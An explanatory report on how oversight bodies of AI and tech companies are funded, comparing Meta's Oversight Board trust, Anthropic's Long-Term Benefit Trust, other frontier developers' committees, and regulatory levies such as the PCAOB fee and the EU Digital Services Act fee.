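# Independent Funding for Corporate AI Oversight Bodies

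## What corporate AI oversight bodies are and who pays for them

A corporate oversight body is a board, council or trust that reviews or constrains a company's decisions and is meant to be independent of its management. The best-known example is the Oversight Board, which Meta (then called Facebook) created to rule on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram. Some developers of frontier models (AI models among the most capable of their time) have bodies with a related purpose. Anthropic has its Long-Term Benefit Trust, OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and Google DeepMind has internal councils. These bodies have very different powers. Meta's board can overturn a content decision, Anthropic's trust elects company directors, and many other bodies only give advice.

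The company under review usually pays for its own oversight body. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warned that a company that funds such a body directly could use the money as leverage to bring the body's decisions closer to its own interests. Independent funding means paying for the work without giving the company that leverage. There is little direct experience to draw on. Meta's board has the longest public record, but it reviews content moderation, not AI models, so anyone applying its lessons to frontier developers has to show why they transfer.

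### What the bodies do and what they spend money on

Schuett and colleagues list six jobs an AI company's oversight body might do. It could advise the board of directors, oversee the release of models and research, support risk assessments, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret the company's ethics principles, or serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Costs vary widely by job. Interpreting principles takes a few well-informed people and a meeting room, while supporting a risk assessment before a release may mean commissioning an audit or a red team, a group of testers who try to make a model misbehave.

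Members' pay is the most visible expense. Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, paid each member of its AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each board meeting attended, and travel. With eleven members and two official meetings a year, that comes to at most $165,000 before travel. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, 22 of them in 2023, work part-time for a reported six-figure sum each, and Schuett and colleagues put that board's whole budget at $20 million a year. (The two totals do not cover the same things, since Axon's leaves out staff.)

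Low pay can make it easier for members of an oversight body to resign. Nine of Axon's eleven members did so in 2022, after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them, and each gave up perhaps $15,000 a year. Someone who relied on the job for a living would give up far more. But Schuett and colleagues doubt that a part-time board can properly review a company's risk management, and they think full-time members would be better placed to work on risk assessments before a release. Members who do more demanding reviews are therefore likely to depend more on whoever pays them.

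The next expense is the secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare cases, commission research and run the body. When Facebook announced its board's funding in late 2019, Brent Harris, the company's director of governance, wrote in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* that he expected the first staff to include a director, case managers, and people for communications, legal work, personnel and research. According to the Oversight Board's *How we are governed*, the director and support staff work for a company owned by the trust, not for Meta. An outside organisation, the Policing Project, did similar work for Axon's board, arranging its meetings, doing research and drafting its reports. A body with no staff must leave that work to its part-time members or to employees of the company it is reviewing.

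Outside expertise can be expensive for an oversight body. It might hire a law or consulting firm, pay an audit firm to examine a model, or work with academics on red-teaming. Schuett and colleagues raise a fair objection that a company open to an outside audit would commission one directly, so the body would only double-check the result, at high cost and for little gain. The objection is weaker when the concern is the company's choice of auditor. A body with its own money can hire a different firm, or ask the same firm a question that the company left out.

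They do not list computing among the expenses, but it matters for frontier models because testers have to run a model, often many times. Testers also need access to the model. The company can provide both as in-kind support, meaning staff time, data, tools, computing or model access in place of money. Meta's board relied on in-kind support from the start. Facebook built the case management tool that members use to see confidential case files, and Harris counted such infrastructure separately from the money for the trust.

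No funding method removes an oversight body's dependence on the company for in-kind support, such as information and access to models. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can withhold information from its overseers, delay it, or hide it in long documents. The company could also withhold or delay access to a model, and without that access even a well-funded body has little to review.

### Six ways of paying

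In the simplest arrangement, the company funds the oversight body from its own budget, and management sets the amount each year along with the company's other spending.

Under a multi-year guarantee, the company promises a minimum budget for several years but keeps the money until each payment is due. The promise is more binding if it is a contract that the oversight body can enforce in court than if it is a statement on the company's website.

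A trust moves the money out of the company. The party that creates and funds the trust, called the settlor, gives the money to trustees, who must use it as the trust agreement requires. If the trust is irrevocable, the settlor cannot cancel it or take the money back. A purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, suits oversight bodies.

How long a trust can fund an oversight body depends on how much money the trust receives. A prepaid fund covers the body's work for a limited number of years, after which someone must make a new payment, called a replenishment. An endowment is large enough for its investment returns to cover the body's costs indefinitely, so it needs no replenishment unless costs outgrow those returns or the investments fail.

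A levy is a compulsory charge on companies in an industry. A rule sets how much each company owes, and a third party, such as a regulator or an industry body that can enforce payment, collects it. Philanthropy means gifts and grants from donors outside the company.

| Way of paying | Who sets the amount | Who holds the money | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly company budget | The company, every year | The company | The company, at the next budget or sooner |
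| Multi-year guarantee | The company, once for the whole term | The company | The company when the term ends; before that, only by breaking its promise |
| Prepaid fund in an irrevocable trust | The settlor sets the total; the trustees approve each year's spending | The trustees | The settlor, by declining to replenish the fund |
| Endowment | The settlor sets the capital; the trustees decide what to spend | The trustees | The trustees, within the terms of the trust |
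| Levy | Whoever makes the rule | The collector, then the body | Whoever can change the rule |
| Philanthropy | The donor | The donor, then the body | The donor, when a grant ends |

Schuett and colleagues regarded company money (paid directly or through a trust) and philanthropy as the only plausible funding sources, and set aside state funding and research grants. A levy fits neither category well, because the money comes from companies that don't choose to give it. Unlike a single company's trust, a levy also requires a rule-maker with authority over the whole industry.

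These funding methods can be combined. For example, a levy can fill a trust, and a company can guarantee that it will replenish a prepaid fund. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an external board might contract with more than one company to build up expertise and spread its costs. Sharing a body would also give each company less financial leverage over it. If ten companies paid equal shares, the departure of one would cost the body a tenth of its income.

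Even with a secure budget, an oversight body can be disbanded by the company that created it. Google shut down its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an eight-member panel, one week after announcing it in 2019, amid protests over some of the members. Senior management can also disband an internal committee at any time. Schuett and colleagues therefore see advantages in a separate legal entity with a contract, though they expect few companies to accept this arrangement, because it would constrain them.

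### Why Meta's trust is a prepaid fund

Facebook sized its initial funding for the Oversight Board Trust to be spent down, not to last as an endowment. It first committed $130 million, which Harris expected to cover office space, staff and travel for at least the board's first two full terms, about six years. That is under $22 million a year, close to the $20 million budget that Schuett and colleagues report. People often call the trust an endowment, understandably, because the money sits in an irrevocable purpose trust and trustees, not Meta, release it.

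The gap between this and an endowment is easy to calculate. Let B be the yearly budget and r the yearly return on the money after allowing for rising costs. An endowment needs capital of

K = B / r

With a budget of $20 million and a return of 4%, K is $500 million, nearly four times what Facebook put up. At the same return, $130 million earns $5.2 million a year, about a quarter of the budget. The rest has to come out of the capital, which shrinks, earns less the following year, and shrinks faster. A fund of size K that is too small to last forever runs out after

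T = −ln(1 − rK/B) / ln(1 + r)

years, or about 7.7 years on these figures. With no return at all it would last 6.5. Investment income buys the board roughly one extra year, and the fund would need to earn more than 15% a year above the growth of its costs to become permanent.

Any further funding is then up to Meta. Harris wrote that Facebook intended to keep funding the board, and that annual reports from the board and the trust would help it assess the need for more money. Meta did make later payments, but its stated intention did not oblige it to, and the trustees' authority over each year's budget covers only the money already in the trust.

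Unlike an endowment, a prepaid fund protects the body less as the money runs down. Just after a large payment, the company can do little to the body through its budget. As the next replenishment approaches, members and staff have more reason to care what the company thinks of them. In the fund's last year, the body is in much the same position as one that depends on a yearly company budget, except that its trustees still control the remaining cash. A company could avoid this by replenishing early, say whenever the balance drops below four years of costs, but it would have to bind itself to do so.

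### Who pays at the frontier developers

Unlike Meta's trust, which holds money to pay for an oversight board, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds votes for company directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a special class of shares, the Class T stock, that lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. By the time of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, the directors the trustees could elect were to make up a majority of the board. According to the same filing, the Class T stock has no economic rights. It brings in no dividends and no share of the company's value, so it cannot fund the Trust.

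The trustees are paid. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, Anthropic stated that trustees own no equity, take no share of profits and are "compensated only for their time and service". Anthropic did not give the amount or name the payer in the announcement. A trustee with shares would gain from a profitable release and lose from a delay. Paying trustees only for their time removes that motive, although they could still want to keep a recurring fee.

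Who appoints the members of an oversight body matters as well as who pays them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees, with existing trustees choosing new ones in consultation with the company. They serve one-year terms, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The trustees decide on renewals. If the company did, such short terms would give it a strong hold over them.

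The agreement that governs the Trust was not public as of October 7, 2026, when loops wrote. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made it public on October 26 by filing it with US regulators among the exhibits to its prospectus. Outsiders, who previously had to rely on the company's summaries, can now check the Trust's terms themselves.

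A company can also pay overseers after they leave the oversight body, by hiring them. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn reports no link between the move and any decision of the Trust. But the possibility of a later job is a financial tie that an endowment or a levy would not remove. A waiting period before trustees may join the company would address it more directly.

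Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund does not fund the Trust, and Kahn notes that the two are separate. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund could, for example, donate to nonprofits or pay groups of people such as workers whom AI has harmed. Because the fund is a wholly owned company, Anthropic keeps control of the shares, which it would not if they were held in an irrevocable trust.

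The fund does give a sense of scale. At the $965 billion valuation from its May 2026 funding round, 5% of Anthropic is worth about $48 billion. The $500 million endowment worked out above for a body with the same budget as Meta's would take roughly 1% of that. A developer of this size could afford to endow an overseer. It should not use its own shares, or the trustees should at least sell them quickly, because a body that depends on the company's stock has a reason to protect the share price.

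When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back the release of a model, remained a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the for-profit company, a stake that OpenAI then valued at roughly $130 billion. On paper, the Foundation can pay for any review the committee might want without asking the company for a budget. But its wealth serves its whole charitable mission, and the size of the stake does not determine what the committee may spend. Most of the Foundation's directors at that time also sat on the company's board. The stake is close to an endowment, but it is invested in the company the committee reviews and loses value if a safety decision costs that company heavily.

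Google DeepMind uses internal oversight bodies. Schuett and colleagues describe its Institutional Review Committee, which in 2023 oversaw the company's human rights policy and had already played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. By 2025 the company also had a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, both under its own executives. The members of an internal body are employees, and the company controls the body's structure, activities and membership. The company also pays for the body from its yearly budget, so reviewers depend on the organisation whose plans they review for their salaries and careers.

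Members of internal councils know how the company works and whom to ask, and they can get information that an outside board might wait months for. That access may be worth a good deal of money to a body that reviews frontier models, since an external body would have to negotiate for it or pay for staff and experts to compensate.

### Who decides next year's budget

These arrangements vary in many details, but proposals for independent funding differ mainly on whether it matters who decides next year's budget.

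Supporters of a trust think the source of the money matters, but that having the company pay several years in advance is enough to protect the overseers. Management then cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the budget, and overseers can work without worrying about displeasing the company. Those who favour a levy or another outside payer answer that a prepaid fund only postpones the problem, since the company still chooses whether to refill it. They think the company should never have a say over the amount. Defenders of a guaranteed budget doubt that independence depends mainly on the source of the money. They expect most of the same independence, at lower cost and with better access to the company, if the company commits to a figure for several years and the secretariat answers to the body rather than to management.

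Each position rests on a guess about how people behave when someone else controls their future income. If reviewers soften their findings as a renewal approaches, a prepaid fund protects their independence least in its final years, and a guarantee protects it least near the end of its term. If they don't, the danger hardly exists, and a company would do better to spend its money on staff, audits and computing than to move it into a trust.

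## The case for locking company money in a trust

Supporters of a trust base their case on the fact that a company cannot punish a ruling by taking back money it has irrevocably given away. Once trustees hold several years of funding, an executive who wants to punish an oversight body by cutting off its funding has to persuade the trustees, who are legally required to spend the money on the body's work.

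### Why money already paid protects reviewers

Schuett and colleagues prefer that a company pay an oversight body's members through a separate entity, because direct funding gives the company leverage. They make a similar case for external bodies in general, arguing that the company's internal incentives affect members of a separate organisation less, so those members can more easily put the public interest first. They also consider an external body a more credible commitment than an internal one. Prepayment adds to that credibility, because a company that has handed over six years of funding has already borne the cost of its promise.

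Who holds the money matters if the company and the oversight body have a dispute. Suppose a company guarantees a five-year budget but stops paying in the second year. The oversight body may have a good legal claim, but it would have to pursue it against a much richer opponent, with no income, while its staff looked for other jobs. If the money were in a trust, the body could keep paying its staff and hearing cases, and the company would have to go to court.

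A company might also cut an oversight body's funding for reasons other than anger at a ruling. A new chief executive may see no point in the body, or the finance department may want savings after a bad year. If the company has already made an irrevocable payment into a trust, later managers can't take that money back.

How well a prepaid fund protects a reviewer depends on how long the money will last compared with the reviewer's contract. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws, members serve three-year terms, for at most nine years in all. If the trust held $80 million and spent $20 million a year, the money would last four years, long enough to pay a newly appointed member for a full term, whatever Meta did next. Members who hoped for a second term and staff who expected to stay longer than four years would still have something to lose.

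A drawback of the trust is that the company can't cut the oversight body's budget if the body is slow or wasteful, so the trust needs some other check on spending. Meta kept certain powers for itself to provide that check, some of which bring back the leverage that the trust was supposed to remove.

### From Meta to a board member's pay

Meta pays money to a corporate trustee, a bank or trust company that holds and invests it. Under the trust agreement that the Oversight Board (2025) publishes, the individual trustees, not the corporate trustee, decide what to spend. There must be between three and six individual trustees. In 2025 they included Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School, according to the Oversight Board's governance page.

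The trust owns a limited liability company, Oversight Board LLC, which can sign contracts and employ people in its own name. According to the LLC agreement published by the Oversight Board (2023), the trustees together are the company's sole owner. They first signed the agreement on October 17, 2019, a day after the trust was created.

The individual trustees automatically become managers of the LLC. The board's three to five co-chairs join them as special managers and, under the bylaws, help develop and approve the yearly budget. Members of the oversight body therefore help set its budget, and Meta has no vote on it. The managers must consider whether the budget fits the board's purpose, reflects its needs and accounts accurately for the previous year's spending.

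To release money, the individual managers send the corporate trustee a written direction to pay the LLC. The corporate trustee must follow a valid direction but has no duty to act without one. *Independence With a Purpose*, Thomas, Duda and Maurer's legal analysis of the trust as it stood in 2019, compares this to a capital call, in which an investment fund's manager asks investors for money as the fund needs it. Most of the cash can stay invested until the board has bills to pay.

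If the managers want money for a purpose that the LLC agreement does not authorise, they can only request it from the individual trustees, who must act solely for the trust when they decide. The same people serve as individual managers and individual trustees, so this check is weaker than it looks on an organisation chart, although they owe a separate duty in each role.

The LLC has a contract with each board member and pays them quarterly, after the board's staff certify that the member has done the work. It also employs those staff and pays for research, travel and offices. A trust and a bank separate the LLC from Meta.

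### Why a purpose trust, and who can enforce it

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse the money. Facebook had no obvious beneficiaries to name, and Thomas and colleagues argue that it could not treat every user of its platforms as one. A charitable trust doesn't need named beneficiaries, but it needs a charitable purpose, such as education, religion or science, and they do not think that reviewing a company's content decisions would qualify.

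That left the noncharitable purpose trust, traditionally used to look after graves, care for animals or pay for the saying of masses. Many American states follow the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that limits such trusts to 21 years. A court applying the code might also strike down a trust as capricious if it held an unreasonably large sum for its purpose. Delaware has neither restriction and allows a trust for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment", for any length of time. Thomas and colleagues explain these rules in general terms, but the limits on duration and size both matter for oversight bodies, because an endowment has to last more than 21 years and be very large relative to a single year's costs.

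A trust without beneficiaries also lacks the people who would normally sue the trustees. The Delaware Code's *§ 3556 Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2019) filled this gap with an enforcer, a person appointed by the trust's terms or, if there is no such person, by the state's Court of Chancery. Delaware has since revised the section, and the wealth manager Northern Trust notes that the changes included a definition of "enforcer". In the newer wording, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, receiving payments from a purpose trust does not by itself make someone a beneficiary, so a board member could not sue as one just because the trust pays the board.

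Meta may be able to sue to enforce the trust. In its 2012 text, § 3303 of the Delaware Code allowed a settlor to sue to enforce a noncharitable trust and to designate other people who could do so. The board's trust agreement mentions "any enforcer" in a clause about liability but doesn't name one.

The trustees do not need an enforcer to refuse if Meta asks for its money back. An enforcer matters if the trustees give in, or if they and Meta agree on a plan that harms the board. Someone other than the trustees would then have to object, and Meta would have no wish to. A lawsuit against the trustees would also be hard to win, because section 6.8.1 makes them liable only for bad faith or reckless indifference to the trust's purpose, which an opponent must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

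A company copying this arrangement could close the gap cheaply by naming an outside enforcer in the agreement, perhaps a university or a civil society group, and setting aside some of the trust's money for legal costs.

### What Meta gave up

Meta's trust has been irrevocable from the start under section 1.4 of Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019). The trustees kept that clause when they restated the agreement in June 2025 and amended it again that December. Under section 1.6, anyone who pays into the trust gives up all interest in the property, subject to the rest of the agreement.

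Meta also gave up control of spending. Section 5.4 of the Oversight Board's trust agreement lists fifteen provisions under which the trustees or the bank need Meta's consent, including those on amendments, the investment plan and the choice of auditor. Payments from the trust to the LLC are not on the list. As long as the trust has money, the managers can keep funding the board even if Meta objects to its rulings.

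Meta cannot cut the trustees' pay by itself either, because that takes an amendment to the agreement, which the trustees would have to approve. The agreement sets their pay at $200,000 a year, or $220,000 for the chair, and raises both figures with inflation from October 2019. A full board of six trustees costs $1.22 million a year before that adjustment.

The bylaws protect board members in a similar way. The individual managers need the trustees' consent to remove a member before their term ends, and can do so only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a content decision. Schuett and colleagues recommend the same protection for AI ethics boards.

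If the individual trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, then under section 8 the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression, which Meta and the trustees choose together. Delaware's Court of Chancery has some power to modify or end a purpose trust, but under the Delaware Code (2023) the trust's own terms override that power where they conflict. Closing the board would therefore save Meta future payments but not return the money it had already paid. That removes one financial reason a company might have for shutting down its overseer.

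Meta makes a smaller concession in the tax clause. For US income tax purposes, it counts as the owner of the trust's assets, and it has waived its right to recover from the trust the tax it pays on their earnings. Income tax therefore does not reduce the trust's returns, so the fund lasts somewhat longer.

### What Meta kept

The most important power Meta kept is over future payments. Under section 1.2, nobody has to put more money into the trust, except that Meta must make up the difference if the trust cannot pay the insurance premiums of the LLC's managers. For anything else, section 6.13 allows the trustees to send Meta a financial report and recommend further funding, which Meta may accept or refuse in its "sole and absolute discretion". Facebook's *Deed of Amendment* (2020) introduced this procedure, though at first the bank made the recommendation.

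In the insurance clause, Meta accepted a binding duty to top up the trust to cover a small expense. A company that wanted to make early replenishment binding could use much the same wording for the board's whole budget.

In the Oversight Board's bylaws, Meta commits to funding the trust upfront for at least six years, which appears stronger than section 1.2. After that, Meta decides on further funding using the trust's annual reports, which it also uses to judge how effectively the board operates. The bylaws give no starting date for the six years, but counted from the creation of the trust, they ended in October 2025. The trust agreement also overrides the bylaws where the two conflict, so the trustees could not use the bylaws to get around section 1.2.

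Anyone else in the United States may add money to the trust if the corporate trustee accepts it, so the board could continue even if Meta refused to contribute. But other donors would be paying for a service to Meta, and few are likely to volunteer.

Meta also appoints the trustees and chooses their chair, whose vote decides ties. With six trustees, the chair and two others can carry an ordinary vote. Meta may not appoint a serving board member, and a disqualification policy rules out people with certain conflicts, but Meta still chooses everyone who directs the trust's spending. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company that can appoint later members of an ethics board could change the board's direction over time. The same reasoning applies to the trustees who control the board's money.

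Meta can also tell trustees to resign, "with or without cause", during set periods, which have grown longer. In 2019, according to Thomas and colleagues, trustees generally served five-year terms. By the time of the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), a trustee served a two-year term and then three-year terms, and Meta could direct a resignation in the last six months of each. The December 2025 text lets Meta do so in the last six months of a term and also during a period at the start of every term after the first. The agreement gives the length of that second period as "sixtwelve (612)" months.

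This looks like an edit from six months to twelve that left the old number in place. The 2023 version had no separate window at the start of a term, so the June 2025 restatement probably added a six-month window and the December amendment doubled it. If twelve is right, Meta can dismiss a trustee without giving a reason during 18 months of every three-year term, compared with six months under the 2023 version.

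For example, a trust might have six trustees, all serving three-year terms with evenly spaced starting dates. The table shows how many would have an open window at some point in the next twelve months.

| Version of the agreement | Months of each three-year term in which Meta can direct a resignation | Trustees of six it could direct to resign within a year |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 6 | 3 |
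| December 2025, if the new window is six months | 12 | 4 |
| December 2025, if the new window is twelve months | 18 | 5 |

A trustee who values a job that pays at least $200,000 a year has a reason to keep Meta content, and that reason now applies for more of each term. This weakens the case for the trust more than any of Meta's powers over investments or accounts, because the trustees are supposed to keep the money out of Meta's control. A company could avoid the problem by letting the trustees choose their own successors, as Anthropic's do, and by allowing removal only for misconduct.

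Outside those windows, Meta can remove a trustee who is formally accused of gross negligence, wilful misconduct, reckless indifference or certain crimes. A complaint filed with law enforcement in any country is enough, even without a charge or conviction. This may be a sensible way to protect the board's reputation, but it means Meta could remove a trustee over a baseless complaint.

Meta's power over investments is weaker. Each year the corporate trustee recommends an investment plan to preserve capital, and both Meta and the individual trustees have to consent. If Meta refuses, the corporate trustee keeps following the last plan that both approved. Meta can therefore block a change in investments, but doing so doesn't stop payments to the board.

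Two other clauses are more troubling in combination. Section 3 lets Meta take any asset out of the trust in exchange for property of equal value, on at least 30 days' notice, in order to secure the tax treatment described above. Section 4.2 requires the corporate trustee to get Meta's consent before selling what the trust owns. Meta could in theory take the trust's cash, replace it with something hard to sell, and then refuse to consent to a sale. The trustees have some protection, because they judge whether the values are equal, and property that the trust cannot freely sell is worth less to it. They could also move cash into the LLC for the board's expenses before the 30 days ran out. Even so, an agreement for another company should allow swaps only for cash or government bonds.

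Meta receives the trust's accounts by the third day of every month, and audited accounts once a year. The stated reason is that Meta, as a listed company, must report its finances to US regulators. The accounts also address part of the objection about waste, since Meta can see where the money goes and investigate suspected fraud, though they don't let it stop a payment. Meta can also use them to work out, almost to the month, when the board will next need its help.

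Finally, neither Meta nor the trustees can amend the agreement alone. The 2023 version also required the corporate trustee's consent, which is now needed only for changes that add to its own duties. A majority of the individual trustees, together with the company that appoints them, can make most changes.

### What an angry executive could do

Suppose the board orders Meta to restore a post that embarrasses a senior executive, who wants to punish the board and has Meta's full authority to act. The trust holds $80 million, and the board costs $20 million a year.

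The next morning, the executive can't take back the $80 million or stop the next transfer to the LLC. Board members keep their contracts and pay. The executive could refuse to approve a new investment plan, but the old one would stay in force. A notice to swap assets would take at least a month to have any effect. Meta could direct a trustee to resign if that trustee's window happened to be open, but the others would go on approving the board's spending. Under a yearly company budget, the same executive could have frozen the board's hiring and travel that same morning.

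The executive's best immediate option is to weaken Meta's in-kind support for the board. The bylaws require Meta to provide enough people to prepare case histories and explain its policies, but the number may vary, and Meta may decline some requests for information on legal, technical or privacy grounds. Moving a few experienced people to other work would slow the board down, and it would be hard to prove that the move was punishment.

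Within a year, the executive could have Meta direct five of the six trustees to resign, if their terms are evenly spread and the new window lasts twelve months. Meta could leave some seats empty, since the agreement requires only three trustees, or fill them with people who want a cheaper board. The new trustees could not return money to Meta or remove a board member over a ruling. As managers, however, they could approve a smaller budget, with the co-chairs taking part in the decision, and turn down candidates for the board. They could also join Meta in amending the agreement or in moving the money to another trust with a similar purpose. They would have a fiduciary duty to serve the trust's purpose, but a court would be unlikely to hold them liable if they acted in good faith.

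That campaign would be slow and visible. The trustees are well-known lawyers, judges and executives, some of whom would probably object in public, and reporters would notice if five of them left. The company could still retaliate, but the trust would force it to act openly and through other people, which deters a company that cares about its reputation.

When the fund runs low, the executive no longer has to do anything. The trustees send Meta their report and ask for more money, and Meta refuses or offers less, without having to give a reason. If anyone asks, it can cite what the annual reports show about the board's efficiency, and nobody outside the company will know whether the ruling played a part.

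The pressure starts well before the money runs out. In this example, the trust would last four years, ignoring investment returns. But the board appoints members for three years, and a careful manager would not sign a contract without the money to honour it. After one year the trust would hold $60 million, exactly three years of costs. From then on, the managers would have to either know that Meta was going to pay again or appoint people they might be unable to pay. A four-year fund therefore lets the board plan independently of Meta's next decision for about one year, and a six-year fund for about three.

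This is the best argument for making the initial payment large and replenishing the fund early. It also means that supporters of a trust are arguing for less than full financial independence. A prepaid trust protects rulings the board makes while the fund is well stocked, and does so better than a yearly budget or a promise the board would have to enforce in court.

### Using the trust for frontier models

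Meta's trust could not simply start paying for reviews of frontier models. Its original purpose was to support a board that ruled on Facebook's content and advised on its content policies. The Oversight Board's 2023 amendment widened this to independent review of "content governance" on one or more online platforms, and to other structures that might arise under a law or regulation. The trust could therefore support similar work for a different social network, or advice on how Facebook should label AI-generated videos. Testing whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon is a different kind of work, because it concerns what the model can do, whether or not anyone posts its output on a platform.

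To pay for such tests, the trustees would have to amend the trust's purpose with Meta's consent. Section 1.5 permits only amendments that the trustees consider necessary or advisable to carry out the existing purpose. The trustees used this power to widen the purpose in 2023, but that change still concerned only content. An enforcer could argue that extending the purpose to model safety would exceed the power. The trustees might instead transfer money to a second trust, but that also needs Meta's consent, and the second trust must have the same or a similar purpose.

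A frontier developer would do better to set up a new trust and state its purpose broadly from the start. The purpose should cover reviewing models before and after release, along with the computing, outside testers and legal advice those reviews require. If it named only the board's members and staff, the trustees might have no authority to pay for tests, even if the trust had plenty of money.

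## The case for taking payment out of the company's hands

A trust can protect the money already in it, but the company still decides whether to add more. Supporters of an outside payer think someone else should set the amount, collect the money or supply it.

Even with an endowment, the company sets the size of the body once, at the start. This is a particular weakness for reviewers of frontier models, because new models can do more than old ones and so take more work to test. A sum that looked generous when the developer paid it may pay for little of that work a few years later. Under a levy, the people responsible for oversight can raise the budget as the work grows, and each company has to pay its share.

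Two public regulators already collect levies of this kind, one for auditors in the United States and one for online platforms in the European Union. Neither is a corporate oversight body, but their records, unlike those of any trust, can show how companies behave when they must pay for an overseer they didn't choose.

### The fee behind the US audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 109 of the act authorises the PCAOB to collect an "accounting support fee" from public companies and broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget*.

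The act divides the public companies' part of the fee by market value. If A is the total due from all of them, and M is the average value of one company's shares over the previous year, that company owes

fee = A × M / (sum of M over all paying companies)

For 2026, companies owe a total of $280.3 million (A), so a company with 1% of the total market value would pay about $2.8 million. Broker-dealers owe another $25.7 million, divided according to their capital. No one negotiates their share, and a company that dislikes the inspectors' findings still owes the same amount.

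The audit firms' clients pay this fee, not the inspected firms themselves. Those clients may want cheap audits and few awkward questions, but they also need investors to trust their accounts. A levy for frontier AI would probably have to fall on the developers themselves, who would have a more direct stake in the findings than audit clients do.

The PCAOB draws up its own budget, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must approve the budget and the fee every year. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), issued on January 22, approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. It also approved a larger cut to the fee, from $375.9 million to $306 million. The fee covers about 85% of the budget.

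The SEC also cut the PCAOB chair's pay by 52% and the other members' pay by 42%, according to CFO Dive. Personnel costs make up about three quarters of the budget, and the acting chair expected the staff to shrink from 864 to 817 by the end of the year.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, called the budget "an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission" in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026). In remarks included in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), he described the SEC's supervision as a crucial check on the PCAOB's authority over audit firms and compared the PCAOB's fee to a tax on public companies.

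The levy protects the PCAOB from the companies that pay it, but not from the officials who approve it. Meta by itself has no such power to approve its trustees' pay. Still, a critical SEC chair left the PCAOB with about nine tenths of its budget, a reduction Thomson Reuters did not consider major, whereas a company that had lost interest in its overseer could decline to refill the trust.

### The European fee on large platforms

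The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these services and charges each provider a yearly fee to cover the work. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, which makes OpenAI subject to the fee. The fee funds supervision of ChatGPT as a service, including risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, but it does not fund testing of unreleased models.

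To set the fee, the Commission first estimates what supervision will cost in the following year. It then divides that cost among the designated services according to their users and the number of days each has been on the list. Finally, it applies a cap. Euronews (2025) gives this as 0.05% of the provider's worldwide profit in the previous financial year. Leaving aside rounding and the question of who makes up any shortfall, a provider with one service owes

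fee = min(C × w / W, 0.0005 × P)

where C is the estimated cost, w is the service's weight for users and days, W is the sum of all the weights, and P is the provider's profit. A provider that earned €2 billion could owe at most €1 million.

That cap would work poorly for frontier developers. Because it is 0.05% of profit, a company that spends more than it earns would owe nothing, however capable its models were. A levy for reviewing models should be based on a measure that rises with the work or the risk, such as spending on computing, or at least revenue.

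The European Commission collects the fee at the end of one year to pay for the next, so its supervisors start each year with the money in hand. For 2025, it levied €58.2 million but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). It will count the €15.7 million surplus towards its 2027 costs. This keeps it from overcharging, but it also prevents it from building a reserve to cover future shortfalls.

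Some of the spending paid for outside expertise of the kind an AI oversight body would need. The Commission spent €1 million on technical help from its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and €3.5 million on nine service contracts, on subjects including recommender systems and financial scams. The Commission, not the platforms, decided what these experts should examine.

The platforms have challenged the fee repeatedly. TikTok argued that the Commission should have relied on the user numbers that companies reported, rather than on estimates from two data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, for every service. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted the use of a common method. Each service's share of the fee depends on its size relative to the others, and the Commission had good reason to doubt that all the companies counted users in the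 same way.

TikTok won anyway, and so did Meta in a parallel case, because the Commission had attached the method to its individual fee decisions. It should have used a delegated act, a kind of rule that requires consulting national experts and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the judges found no error in the duty to pay, so they kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to redo them. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the companies got no money back in the meantime.

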